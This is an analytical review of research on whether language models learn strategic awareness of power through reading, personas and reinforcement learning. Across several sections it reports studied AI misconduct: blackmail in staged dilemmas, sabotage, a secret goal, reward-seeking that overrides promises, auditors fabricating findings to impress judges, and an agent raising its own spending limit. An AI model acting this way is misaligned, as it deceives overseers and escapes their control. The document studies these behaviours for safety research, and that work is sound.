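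This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a network trained on text can only imitate the surface of what it reads, but it is weaker against Oakeshott, because anyone can state where the Eiffel Tower is. Grammar is a better precedent, because most speakers follow grammatical rules without being able to state them, and Budding reports fairly robust evidence that language models represent those rules. A comparable experiment for politics would look for whatever in the model represents the deputy's control of purchasing, alter it, and check whether the model's forecasts about promotions, alliances and who keeps quiet in meetings all changed accordingly.

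The experiment would be worth doing because a model can make accurate forecasts for the wrong reasons. Budding describes an image classifier that appeared to recognise horses but was relying on a watermark found in all the horse pictures. A language model might similarly predict a courtier's fall from the ominous tone in which historians introduce doomed courtiers, in which case it would be of little use to a courtier even though it did well when tested on histories.

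### How people acquire political skill

Research on workplaces gives the practice view some support. The management scholar Gerald Ferris and colleagues define political skill as the ability to understand other people at work and to use that understanding to influence them in pursuit of personal or organisational goals. Like Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness, theirs requires using the understanding as well as having it. Their questionnaire, the Political Skill Inventory (2005), covers social astuteness, interpersonal influence, networking ability and apparent sincerity.

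In *Political Skill in Organizations* (2007), Ferris and colleagues treat political skill as partly disposition and partly something people develop, for example through mentoring and practice with feedback. But much of the research relies on people's ratings of their own skill and on correlations, which may arise because politically skilled people are better at attracting mentors. Showing that political skill comes only from practice would take a trial in which some people worked with mentors and others spent the same time reading.

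A test of unwritten judgment in language models could be just as hard to interpret. Judging research proposals, for example, is a good example of what Oakeshott called practical knowledge. Researchers learn it from supervisors and failed projects, and few could write down how they do it. If models did little better than guessing which of two proposals experts would prefer, they might lack practice, but they might also have had too little to read, because researchers rarely publish their rejected proposals or the reasons for rejecting them. If the problem is too little reading, the missing knowledge would be of Collins's relational kind, and a large archive of reviewed proposals might supply it.

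### A test of what practice adds

To find out whether practice is necessary, researchers could give a model trained only to predict text just enough software to send and receive messages. The model would play the deputy in an imaginary hospital, with experienced administrators playing the other staff. The researchers would invent some of the hospital's conventions, so that no training text could contain them. For comparison, administrators new to this hospital would also play the deputy.

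If the model did as well as the administrators on its first attempt, political skill would not come only from practice. If it did worse, the researchers could give one copy a written briefing on the local facts and another copy the records of twenty earlier negotiations. A third copy would take part in twenty negotiations, with a colleague correcting its mistakes, and would be trained further after each negotiation. If the briefing helped, that would mean the model had lacked information. If the records helped more than the briefing, that would mean it could learn the skill by reading the right text.

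Even if only the third copy improved, this might not show that it had to act in order to learn, because the corrections contain information that the briefing and the records lack. A fourth copy should therefore train on complete transcripts of the third copy's negotiations, including every correction. If the fourth copy did as well as the third, the model would have needed the corrections but not the practice. If it did clearly worse, despite equal amounts of training, that would be strong evidence for the practice view. The researchers should also ask each copy what the deputy ought to do, because models sometimes fail to act on correct judgments.

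## The view that models act out characters found in text

In the experiment just described, a model would play the deputy. According to the persona view, a language model is always playing a character. On this view, an agent that schemes to keep its spending permissions does so because the text in its context resembles a story about a schemer, and the model continues the story.

### How training and prompts select a character

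Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, give a detailed version of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They begin with a short story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, unaware that he has wanted it for months, and he writes a lukewarm reference that leaves her with little chance. The researchers argue that writing this requires a model to represent what each character wants and believes. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A persona can be formal at work and casual with friends, but its values stay the same.

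Pretraining teaches the model many personas, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. This would explain why models trained to slip security holes into code when answering ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways. Models did not show this wider change when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because writing bad code on request is not a sign of malice.

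A prompt can still make a model play other characters. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Google's Gemma 2 27B, told to act as a judge, introduced itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI designed to emulate one. When the researchers shifted the network's internal activity away from the Assistant, it said "I am the gavel, the scale of justice". Marks and colleagues report that the direction used for this shift already exists in base models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant.

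In *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) argued that developers left the Assistant badly underspecified. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) summarises the problem: the character has a job but no life story, no memory of earlier conversations and no clear idea of what kind of thing it is. The model has to fill these gaps, and what people have written about AI is an obvious source. If the model draws on that writing, stories about scheming computers could affect how an assistant behaves even when nobody has asked it to play one.

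### Whose knowledge of power it is

On this view, a model does use what it has learned about power. David's reference damages Linda because the model has learned how references work. But that knowledge is part of David's character and fits his position, so it may not suit the model's own situation.

Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that ran a vending machine business and told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. They attribute such mistakes to the human personas the model draws on. An AI purchasing agent could make the same kind of mistake about power. It might do the administrator a favour, hoping for a higher spending limit next month, as an ambitious clerk would, even though it will not remember the favour by then.

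Fictional AIs can be equally poor guides. Researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model supplied the goal of making paperclips. It then reasoned, sensibly enough, that nobody could detect the goal unless it brought the subject up. But the goal itself came from writing about AI takeover, where it is a stock example. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that training had rewarded it.

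Carlsmith's test questions ask what would happen to "me", and it is not obvious who that is on the persona view. In the discussion of the essay, nostalgebraist argued against having the assistant think of itself as a language model, partly because the network is the simulator and the assistant is only a character it simulates. In practice, the purchasing agent only needs the character's beliefs about its login, limits and memory to be true of the system that is running. A persona that had such beliefs and used them in planning would satisfy Carlsmith's definition. The persona view therefore doesn't rule out strategic awareness, but it gives a reason to doubt that a character assembled from novels and memoirs will have it.

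### Changing what models read about AI

If models act out characters, changing the AI characters in their training text should change how they behave. Tice and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs chose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

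The researchers then put 4,174 two-choice questions to the models, which they prompted to answer as an AI assistant. In one, the system is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The misaligned choice was always one that would help with many possible goals, for instance by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would carry over. The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

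| Text about AI in training | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Reading about well-behaved AIs had a large effect that carried over to new questions. The effect of reading about more badly behaved ones was small and did not carry over. The documents about aligned AIs, about 2,800 for each matching question, also explained why the AI had avoided the misaligned action. So the model that chose misaligned actions least often had read a great deal about their advantages. It more likely avoided them because it had learned to expect different behavior from an AI assistant, as the persona view predicts.

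In a comment on *the void*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic objected that post-training would outweigh the effect of text about misaligned AI. He argued that if a model had only a "good" and a "bad" persona, such text might slightly shift the balance between them, but post-training applies vastly more pressure. Another commenter replied that many characters, including some deceptive ones, would behave well throughout post-training, and that earlier training text could affect which of them the model ends up with.

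The results partly support both sides. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on text about aligned AIs chose misaligned actions 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra text about misaligned AIs also chose them less often than the ordinary model, perhaps because clear examples of bad behaviour make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. Tice and colleagues did not use the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that leading developers now rely on. Their test also measures which option a small model picks in a single exchange, which is weak evidence of whether it could carry that option out.

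Minder and colleagues tried to build the desired character into pretraining by adding short first-person reflections, written to follow a set of values, to about a tenth of the documents. On unfamiliar dilemmas about AI risk, 3-billion-parameter models that saw the reflections from the start did 19 percentage points better than those that saw them only near the end. At the smaller of the two scales tested, the advantage was about 4 points. The benefits shrank when the post-training examples did not match the character, which suggests that post-training has to attach the Assistant to a persona the model already knows. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding stories and articles about AIs in the last 1 percent of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. The two results may not conflict, because these documents were not reflections in the assistant's own voice.

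In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's commercial Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions, including blackmail, in staged dilemmas. They concluded that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on its expectations of how an AI would behave in one. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude, along with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

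Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced the model's own misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of examples in which an AI resisted temptation. On the persona view, this is because good advice is evidence of the adviser's good character, which the model learns to act out. But someone who thinks reading is enough could say that the model learned general reasons and applied them to its own case, so the result fits both views.

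Some of these gains might be lost if models come to see themselves differently. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Hubinger's warning that things could get far worse when models begin to think of themselves as superhuman AIs, which the training text appears to portray much more negatively.

### Anecdotes and leading scenarios

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Enthusiasm collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

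The paper finds similar weaknesses in the story of GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA, which Ngo and colleagues offered as an example of a model using knowledge about itself. A researcher suggested hiring a person through TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. The prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether they hinted at the lie. The episode still shows that the model could produce a suitable excuse, but it is poor evidence that the model would come up with such a plan unprompted.

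Many experiments also lack a suitable control. Suppose researchers tell a model to complete its task at all costs, then tell it to shut down, and it sometimes carries on. The paper suggests testing the same conflict in a harmless setting, for example by telling a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. If the model wavers just as often, the shutdown result may only show that models handle contradictory instructions inconsistently. In the blackmail experiment, the designers had closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

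The paper compares a model to an actor, who may convincingly play someone who locks up dissidents without being inclined to do so in real life. This fits the persona view well, but some of the evidence for that view is weak by the paper's standards. The blazer and paperclip stories are anecdotes, and the paperclip story began when researchers put the words "secret goal" into the model's reasoning. The training experiments are stronger evidence because they compare otherwise similar models.

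Some evidence also suggests that a model's preferences can affect what it writes for characters other than the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and had the model continue the *user's* text. When heads meant a task the Assistant likes and tails meant one it dislikes, the model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The base model showed no such bias on average across similar prompts. The Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

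Marks and colleagues also consider a system that learns to switch between characters until one of them keeps the user talking. The system would gain influence over the user even though none of its characters wanted it. Someone who explained strategic behaviour only by what each character wanted would miss this.

### Played parts with real tools

The comparison with an actor fails once the model has tools, because its actions then have real effects. If a purchasing agent plays a scheming computer and raises its own spending limit, the limit really is higher and the research group pays the bill. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), an early statement of the persona view, accepts this point. It says that once a dialogue agent can affect the world through tools such as email, the distinction between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one "starts to look a little moot".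 The comparison also fails because an actor has a life offstage, to which the part is a poor guide, whereas the paper describes a dialogue agent as "role-play all the way down".

In *Humans Are Voids Too*, Kind (2025) replies to nostalgebraist that people play parts too, since even someone speaking as "themselves" is speaking as a character they have chosen. Someone playing a part can still have real power, as does a minister who performs loyalty to a king for thirty years while holding office and controlling money.

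The persona view therefore changes the explanation of strategic behaviour more than its consequences, but it also changes what we should expect to trigger that behaviour. If an agent plans with a model of its own power, the risk should rise as its opportunities grow, for example when it can get more computing time. For an agent that acts out characters, a suspicious tone in the prompt or an unfamiliar name could matter more than what it could gain.

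### A test of consistency across framings

Researchers could test whether a model's beliefs about its own power change with the character it plays by changing the framing while keeping the system's real position fixed. The effect of the name Claude already shows that behaviour is not fully consistent. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that the network's internal activity differs between languages, though these differences need not affect planning. In April 2026 nostalgebraist wrote in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent* that assistants' personas seemed to be becoming less coherent even as the models became more capable. None of this evidence measures whether a model's beliefs about its own power change.

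Researchers could give the purchasing agent the same login, limit and remaining jobs every time, but introduce it variously as Claude, a nameless program, an ambitious clerk, and the computer in a thriller. They should record what the agent expects to happen as well as what it does, because a conscientious character and a scheming one will want different things but can still agree that the administrator can revoke the login. If the thriller's computer expects to survive a revoked login by hiding in the network, while the clerk expects to lose a salary, the forecasts depend on the character. If every version correctly predicts what a higher limit would allow and who could take it away, the model has a stable representation of the system's position across characters.

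A prompt that calls the agent a clerk can also lead it to answer as a clerk would, so the most informative results would come from tool use that actually changes the agent's access. Consistent behavior alone would not be enough evidence, because developers try to produce an Assistant that behaves the same way everywhere. Researchers could add a fact about the system that few characters in the training text would have had to consider, such as that a copy with no memory of today's work will take over at midnight. Whatever name or genre the prompt used, a planner that understood its position would leave the copy a note about any higher limit it had obtained.

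## The view that training in action turns knowledge into skill

The intermediate view is that text supplies a model with possible strategies, and reinforcement learning on tasks with real consequences then selects the ones that work and ties them to the situations where they do. For example, an agent might learn to leave its successor a useful note without working out its own position. If agents that leave notes finish more jobs, and training rewards finished jobs, the habit will spread.

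### What reading leaves out

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems will soon learn mostly from data they generate by acting and observing the results. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton invented several basic methods of reinforcement learning. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof-checking system.

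Silver and Sutton think that a system trained only on human thought inherits its mistakes. A system trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by invoking spirits. People abandoned such ideas by testing them against the world, and an agent that cannot run such tests becomes an "echo chamber" of what people already believe. This worry seems at least as serious for political advice, which people rarely test as carefully as they test physics.

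What the score measures also matters. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as the price a supplier finally accepts after a negotiation by email. A manager might instead score an email on how shrewd it sounds, before anyone sends it. An agent that learns from the manager's scores is unlikely to discover a tactic that the manager underrates.

Sutton went further in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel, arguing that language models don't have a model of the world but imitate people who do. He said they can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. Patel objected that a model can answer when asked how a user is likely to respond. Sutton agreed, but said the model would not be surprised or change if the user did something else. Patel replied that models do notice mistakes and change course while working on a problem. But they usually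 don't carry these corrections over to the next conversation unless someone trains them further or gives them a memory.

Patel also put the intermediate view to Sutton, suggesting that imitation gives a model a reasonable starting point, so that it gets some answers right, and training can build on those successes. Sutton rejected this, arguing that prior knowledge has to be a hint about some truth, and that text prediction has no goal that would make one action better than another. His objection seems too strict, because once training scores negotiations by price, a tactic from a merchant's memoir can prove to be a good or bad hint about how to get a lower price. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said that imitation could "obviously" help models learn from ground truth.

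### How training selects a tactic

Reinforcement learning can select between tactics because a model's behaviour varies randomly between attempts, and training reinforces the attempts that score above average.

Suppose the purchasing agent negotiates with suppliers of computing time, and its score is the money it saves. From its reading, it knows the tactic of getting a rival's quote before discussing price, but it does this in only 5 percent of attempts. The tactic saves $90 on average, and everything else it tries saves $30. A simple update rule is:

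new probability = old probability × (the tactic's average saving ÷ the average saving over all attempts)

At first, the average saving over all attempts is 0.05 × $90 + 0.95 × $30 = $33. The probability of seeking a rival quote therefore rises to 0.05 × 90/33, or about 14 percent. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Updates | Attempts that use a rival quote | Average saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | $33 |
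| 1 | 14% | $38 |
| 2 | 32% | $49 |
| 3 | 59% | $65 |
| 4 | 81% | $79 |
| 5 | 93% | $86 |

The numbers are invented, and real training is noisier because it updates the network's connections from a limited sample of attempts. But the example shows how a tactic can go from rare to common without anyone telling the model that it is good.

The same rule can make the model's use of the tactic depend on the situation. Suppose some suppliers have no competitors, and mentioning a rival annoys them, so the tactic saves only $10. After one update, the probability that the model uses the tactic with those suppliers falls from 5 percent to 1.7 percent. If the model can tell the two kinds of supplier apart, it can learn when to use the tactic without needing a further maxim. This partly answers Ryle's regress.

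Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general version of this calculation. For any trait that an observer can score from a model's output, the change in its average level after an update is

change = Cov(*w*, *s*)

Here *s* is how strongly an output shows the trait, and *w* is the output's new probability divided by its old one. In the first update above, *w* is 2.73 for attempts with a rival quote and 0.91 for the others. The covariance is 0.086, which is the rise from 5 to about 14 percent. The formula is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average level of a trait.

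A trait can therefore spread without raising reward itself, as long as it tends to accompany something that does. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a user's hint in the prompt, rewarding only correct answers. The covariance still closely tracked changes in how far wrong hints swayed the model. In the purchasing example, when the agent mentions rival quotes, it might often be bluffing, because negotiators in its reading often bluffed. Training on savings alone would then make bluffing more common, even if honest quotes worked just as well.

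### Why prior reading matters

If the agent never seeks a rival quote, the old probability in the update rule is zero, and so is the new one. Soubki and colleagues make the same point about their equation, noting that a trait that appears in no output can't increase or decrease, however much reward it would have brought.

Very rare tactics have almost the same problem. In their arithmetic experiment, each training run scored 12,800 responses. A tactic that appears in 5 percent of responses would appear about 640 times in a run. One that appears once in a million responses would have about a 1 percent chance of appearing at all. A model that has read thousands of accounts of bargaining starts with many tactics common enough to test.

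Reading can also affect which of several good tactics a model ends up using. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the outcome depends on the strategies a model explores early. If the agent often asks for a bulk discount and this works fairly well, training will make it ask more often, leaving it fewer chances to find out that rival quotes work better. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies similar reasoning to motives, since training can only reward or penalize the motives that the model explores.

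Training can make a tactic more likely even if the model has never tried it, because network connections are shared and rewarding one tactic can strengthen a related one. Training can also work without human examples. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess and Go without human games and found strategies that changed how people play. Sutton takes this as evidence that human knowledge is the wrong place to start. But a board game has a short list of legal moves, so even a beginner who plays at random will try useful ones. An agent that typed random characters to an administrator would wait a very long time for its first success.

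### Learning who keeps the score

Training could select a general habit of working out what the scorer rewards and providing it, rather than a separate tactic for each kind of task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). A reward-seeking model represents its grader, meaning whatever scores or monitors it, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In one evaluation, the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even ones.

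Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that the grader preferred a certain coding style, while another authority, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. If a model follows the grader, the two copies should write different code, and the size of the difference measures how strongly the model follows it. The texts included a second authority because a model that read only about the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

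Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the difference stayed small throughout. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, but the early version's belief made little difference.

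To check the method, they measured a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its tasks. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This suggests that the measure detects a real tendency, but it doesn't show how widespread reward-seeking is. The pseudonymous researcher vigji tried the experiment on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the o3 result may depend on details of that run.

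Seeing a score may also be enough to make a model pursue it. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) studied agents that can see their own payoff, such as on a balance or dashboard. They found that reinforcement learning could make an agent pursue the displayed payoff at the expense of the real task in areas outside its training.

One explanation is variety in training. A trick for passing one kind of coding test earns reward only on that test, while working out what the grader wants can earn reward on any kind of task. If developers spread the same amount of training over more kinds of task, the model practises each trick less, but it practises the general habit no less. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common, and tests it on several models. The framework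 predicts that more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. The result was similar in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, where reward-seeking could dominate with enough variety even if it was very rare at the start.

### Is this strategic awareness?

A model that adapts to its grader resembles a courtier who studies the king's moods. It represents a party with power over it, and its behaviour changes when that representation changes, which goes beyond repeating what it has read about power.

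But a high score doesn't in itself give a model power, such as money, access or allies that it could use for other goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as a model that wants a high score on the current episode, meaning the task it is working on. Such a model doesn't need to consider what the score will make possible later, or to think of the grader as a ruler. Schoen, one of the researchers on the o3 study, writes that the grader in models' reasoning does not seem to be a particular person or other human authority, and that models working on code sometimes search for a literal grading program.

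Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that want it in order to avoid modification or gain influence later. A model that wanted approval for influence would come much closer to Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness, because it would be planning around the effects of power. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two, so reward-seeking is better seen as one part of strategic awareness unless further evidence shows that a model cares about its score because of what the score leads to.

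Sutton's account of an agent separates the policy, which determines what the agent does in each situation, from the "transition model", which predicts what will follow from each action. Reward changes the policy directly, but an agent learns its transition model mainly by seeing what happens. Reward could therefore make the purchasing agent excellent at getting discounts without improving its understanding of why suppliers give them.

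However, language models can reason in words before they act, and training can reinforce that reasoning too. If the agent does better when it first considers how a supplier or administrator will react, training should make it do so more often. That would supply the weakest step in the argument that reading is enough, which is getting the model to use what it already knows. Researchers have used fine-tuning in this way to narrow the gap between what models conclude and what they do.

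### Does practice at other tasks carry over to politics?

Developers can easily score tasks that a program can check, such as code that has to pass tests. Political success is much harder to score. The hospital deputy may need a year to find out whether a concession was wise, and nobody can rerun the reorganisation with a different email. A model that has practised mostly on code may therefore be much better at coding than at politics. Systems trained to play Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, are an exception, but the rules of the game determine who won.

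Sutton proposes that an agent facing slow rewards learn to predict long-term success. A chess program that captures a piece raises its estimate of its chance of winning, and this rise rewards the capture immediately. The founder of a company can likewise learn from signs of progress years before selling it. But a chess program can check its estimates against millions of finished games, and there are far fewer finished reorganisations to learn from.

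Developers could let models practise on simulated colleagues and have another model judge the results, but then the models are rewarded for impressing the judge. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to question other models and uncover hidden behaviour. Under their first scoring methods, it learned to persuade its judge by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it had not established, and it got no better at investigating.

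Results were much better when the judge compared two investigations of the same model and some of the investigated models had nothing to hide. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then matched the larger Opus 4.6 at auditing, and its skill carried over to harder cases in different software. So a model can learn conversational skill through practice and use it outside the training setting, at least when questioning other AI systems.

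Broader habits may also carry over. Researchers at OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios meant to encourage beneficial traits improved behaviour on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training didn't cover. This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's remark to Patel that "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." But the OpenAI tests, like Che and Wu's, mainly concern what a model is inclined to do, and a model can be inclined to consider other people's interests, or to chase a score, without knowing what a curt reply from an administrator means.

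Some habits from coding should help in an office, such as checking whether an action worked and finding out what the other side requires. Others could do harm. A coding agent learns that it can try again after a failure, because the test program runs the same way on the fortieth attempt as on the first. But an administrator who has refused a higher spending limit three times will not treat a fourth request like the first, and an agent that has practised only on programs has had little reason to learn this.

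## Whether models act on what they know

An agent that has practised only on programs may still be able to tell a user that a fourth request for a higher limit will annoy the administrator. If it then sends the fourth request anyway, it has not acted on what it knows. It may have failed to use what it learned about administrators in training, or it may have predicted the administrator's reaction correctly and still chosen badly. The two failures require different experiments to study and have different remedies.

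### From facts in training to behaviour

Out-of-context reasoning means using facts learned in training that are not in the current prompt. Berglund and colleagues introduced the term in 2023, in *Taken out of context*. In their main experiment, as summarised in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), they fine-tuned a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots. One description said that a chatbot called Pangolin speaks German, but the model saw no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they later prompted the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German.

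Later experiments required more inference. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained models on examples that each gave only partial information about a concept, and found that the models could work out the concept and apply it to new tasks. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on the names and descriptions of invented chatbots, again without sample dialogue. When shown replies typical of a chatbot, the model could correctly name at least one of the chatbots. Training on a chatbot's description also helped the model adopt that chatbot's behaviour in later training. This is consistent with the view that models learn possible strategies from reading and come to use them through practice.

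The reward-seeking experiment on o3 relied on the same ability, since invented articles about a grader's preferences changed the code the model wrote. But training can also have broad effects that don't involve reasoning from facts. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a model that learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds and then behaved in general as if it lived in that century. The model may simply have taken on a character rather than reasoned from facts.

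Answering in German as Pangolin requires only one fact, but strategy usually requires combining facts from different documents, and models are much worse at this. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on biomedical and academic facts that were almost all new to them. In one example, a model learns that embryos express the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The model must then name the drug that targets genes that embryos express.

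The models recalled at least 97 percent of the individual facts but correctly answered only 5 to 18 percent of these two-step questions. They correctly answered 77 to 98 percent when they only had to find what two facts had in common, such as the one gene that carries two drugs. The answers to these questions were also the answers to questions they had trained on.

To find out what was going wrong, Dai and colleagues looked at where in the network the knowledge was. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. If a fact becomes available only in a late layer, after the middle layers have combined facts, the model can recite it but can't reason with it. The researchers copied the network's internal representation of the entity in the question, such as "embryo", from one layer to another and let the computation continue. This added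 no information, yet it made the models between 2.2 and 6.2 times as accurate on two-step questions.

That is good evidence that the models had stored facts they were failing to use. But the researchers tried many locations and reported the most effective one, so the result doesn't show that a model could find the right layer on its own. Even at that location, no model got much more than half of the two-step questions right.

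Ordinary fine-tuning may stop too early to fix this. Once a model recites a fact correctly, its remaining error is so small that further training barely changes the network. Dai and colleagues therefore added a training objective that pulled the middle layer's representation toward that of a deeper layer. Accuracy on two-step questions improved in all four models they tested and nearly doubled on Qwen2.5, with no loss of recall.

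These models learned their facts from isolated questions and answers. In pretraining text, a fact such as treasurers' control of spending appears in a wide range of contexts, including many in which someone reasons from it. It would be wrong to expect the same failure there, so the result probably matters most for facts that the training text rarely mentions, such as one company's approval rules or facts about the model itself.

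### From belief to action

Suppose an agent does form a belief about what someone else will do. Its *best response* is the action with the highest expected payoff given that belief. Imagine a game in which a player and a rival each choose A or B at the same time:

| Player's action | Payoff if the rival plays A | Payoff if the rival plays B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 3 |

If the player thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the rival will play A, the expected payoffs are:

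- action A: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8
- action B: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.1

B is the best response, and a player who holds this belief but chooses A gives up 1.3 points. The belief needn't be precise, because B is better whenever the chance of the rival playing A is above five ninths (about 0.56). A player who estimates that chance at 0.6 when it is really 0.8 still chooses correctly.

A model shows a *knowing-doing gap* when it believes or reasons correctly but doesn't act accordingly. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap in Google's Gemma 2 27B with a game in which the model presses one of several buttons, each with a different average reward. They asked the model to follow a standard algorithm that scores each button by its average reward so far, plus a bonus that is larger the less often the model has tried it. The model correctly worked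 out which button scored highest in 87 percent of cases. When it did, it chose that button only 21 percent of the time, and it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried 58 percent of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64 percent).

The model failed mostly because it explored too little. When Schmied and colleagues had it try every button at the start, it performed almost as well as the algorithm. An agent with this weakness might explain why a standing permission would be worth trying, then keep asking for the one-off exceptions that have worked before.

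Reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning, scored by the rewards it led to, reduced how much reward the smaller 2B and 9B models lost to poor choices. The 2B model also tried 12 percent more of the buttons, and its average result at noughts and crosses against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win every time. However, the 87 percent figure comes from the 27B model, so these gains are only indirect evidence that training gets models to act on their correct calculations.

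### Beliefs inside the network

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for beliefs in the network's internal activity as well as in its answers. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three kinds of game:

- **Repeated two-action games:** the model sees the payoffs and the opponent's past moves, but not the fixed odds with which the opponent chooses.
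- **A version of Kuhn poker:** three players bet over up to three rounds, each holding one hidden card from a deck of 20.
- **The Chameleon:** four players give one-word clues about a secret word that one of them, the chameleon, doesn't know. The others try to identify the chameleon, who tries to blend in and guess the word.

The researchers trained a simple formula, called a probe, to predict the hidden information from the network's activity just before it acted. They compared this prediction, which they call the model's internal belief, with what the model said when asked. The internal belief was more accurate than the model's answer for four of the five hidden quantities. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which they had to use a cruder method of reading the network.

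A probe might compute the answer itself rather than read it from the model, so Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple formula on the information in the prompt. The formula did almost as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's odds, which takes little more than counting past moves. But it did no better than chance at harder tasks, such as deciding which of two types of opponent the model faced, so the model must have done some of the inference for those tasks.

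Probes of the larger models' internal beliefs identified the opponent's type correctly more than 75 percent of the time when this took one step of inference, but less than 65 percent of the time when it took two. The models Dai and colleagues tested had similar trouble combining facts. The beliefs also responded less and less to new evidence as a game went on. An agent with this weakness could misjudge an administrator whose attitude changes halfway through a long negotiation.

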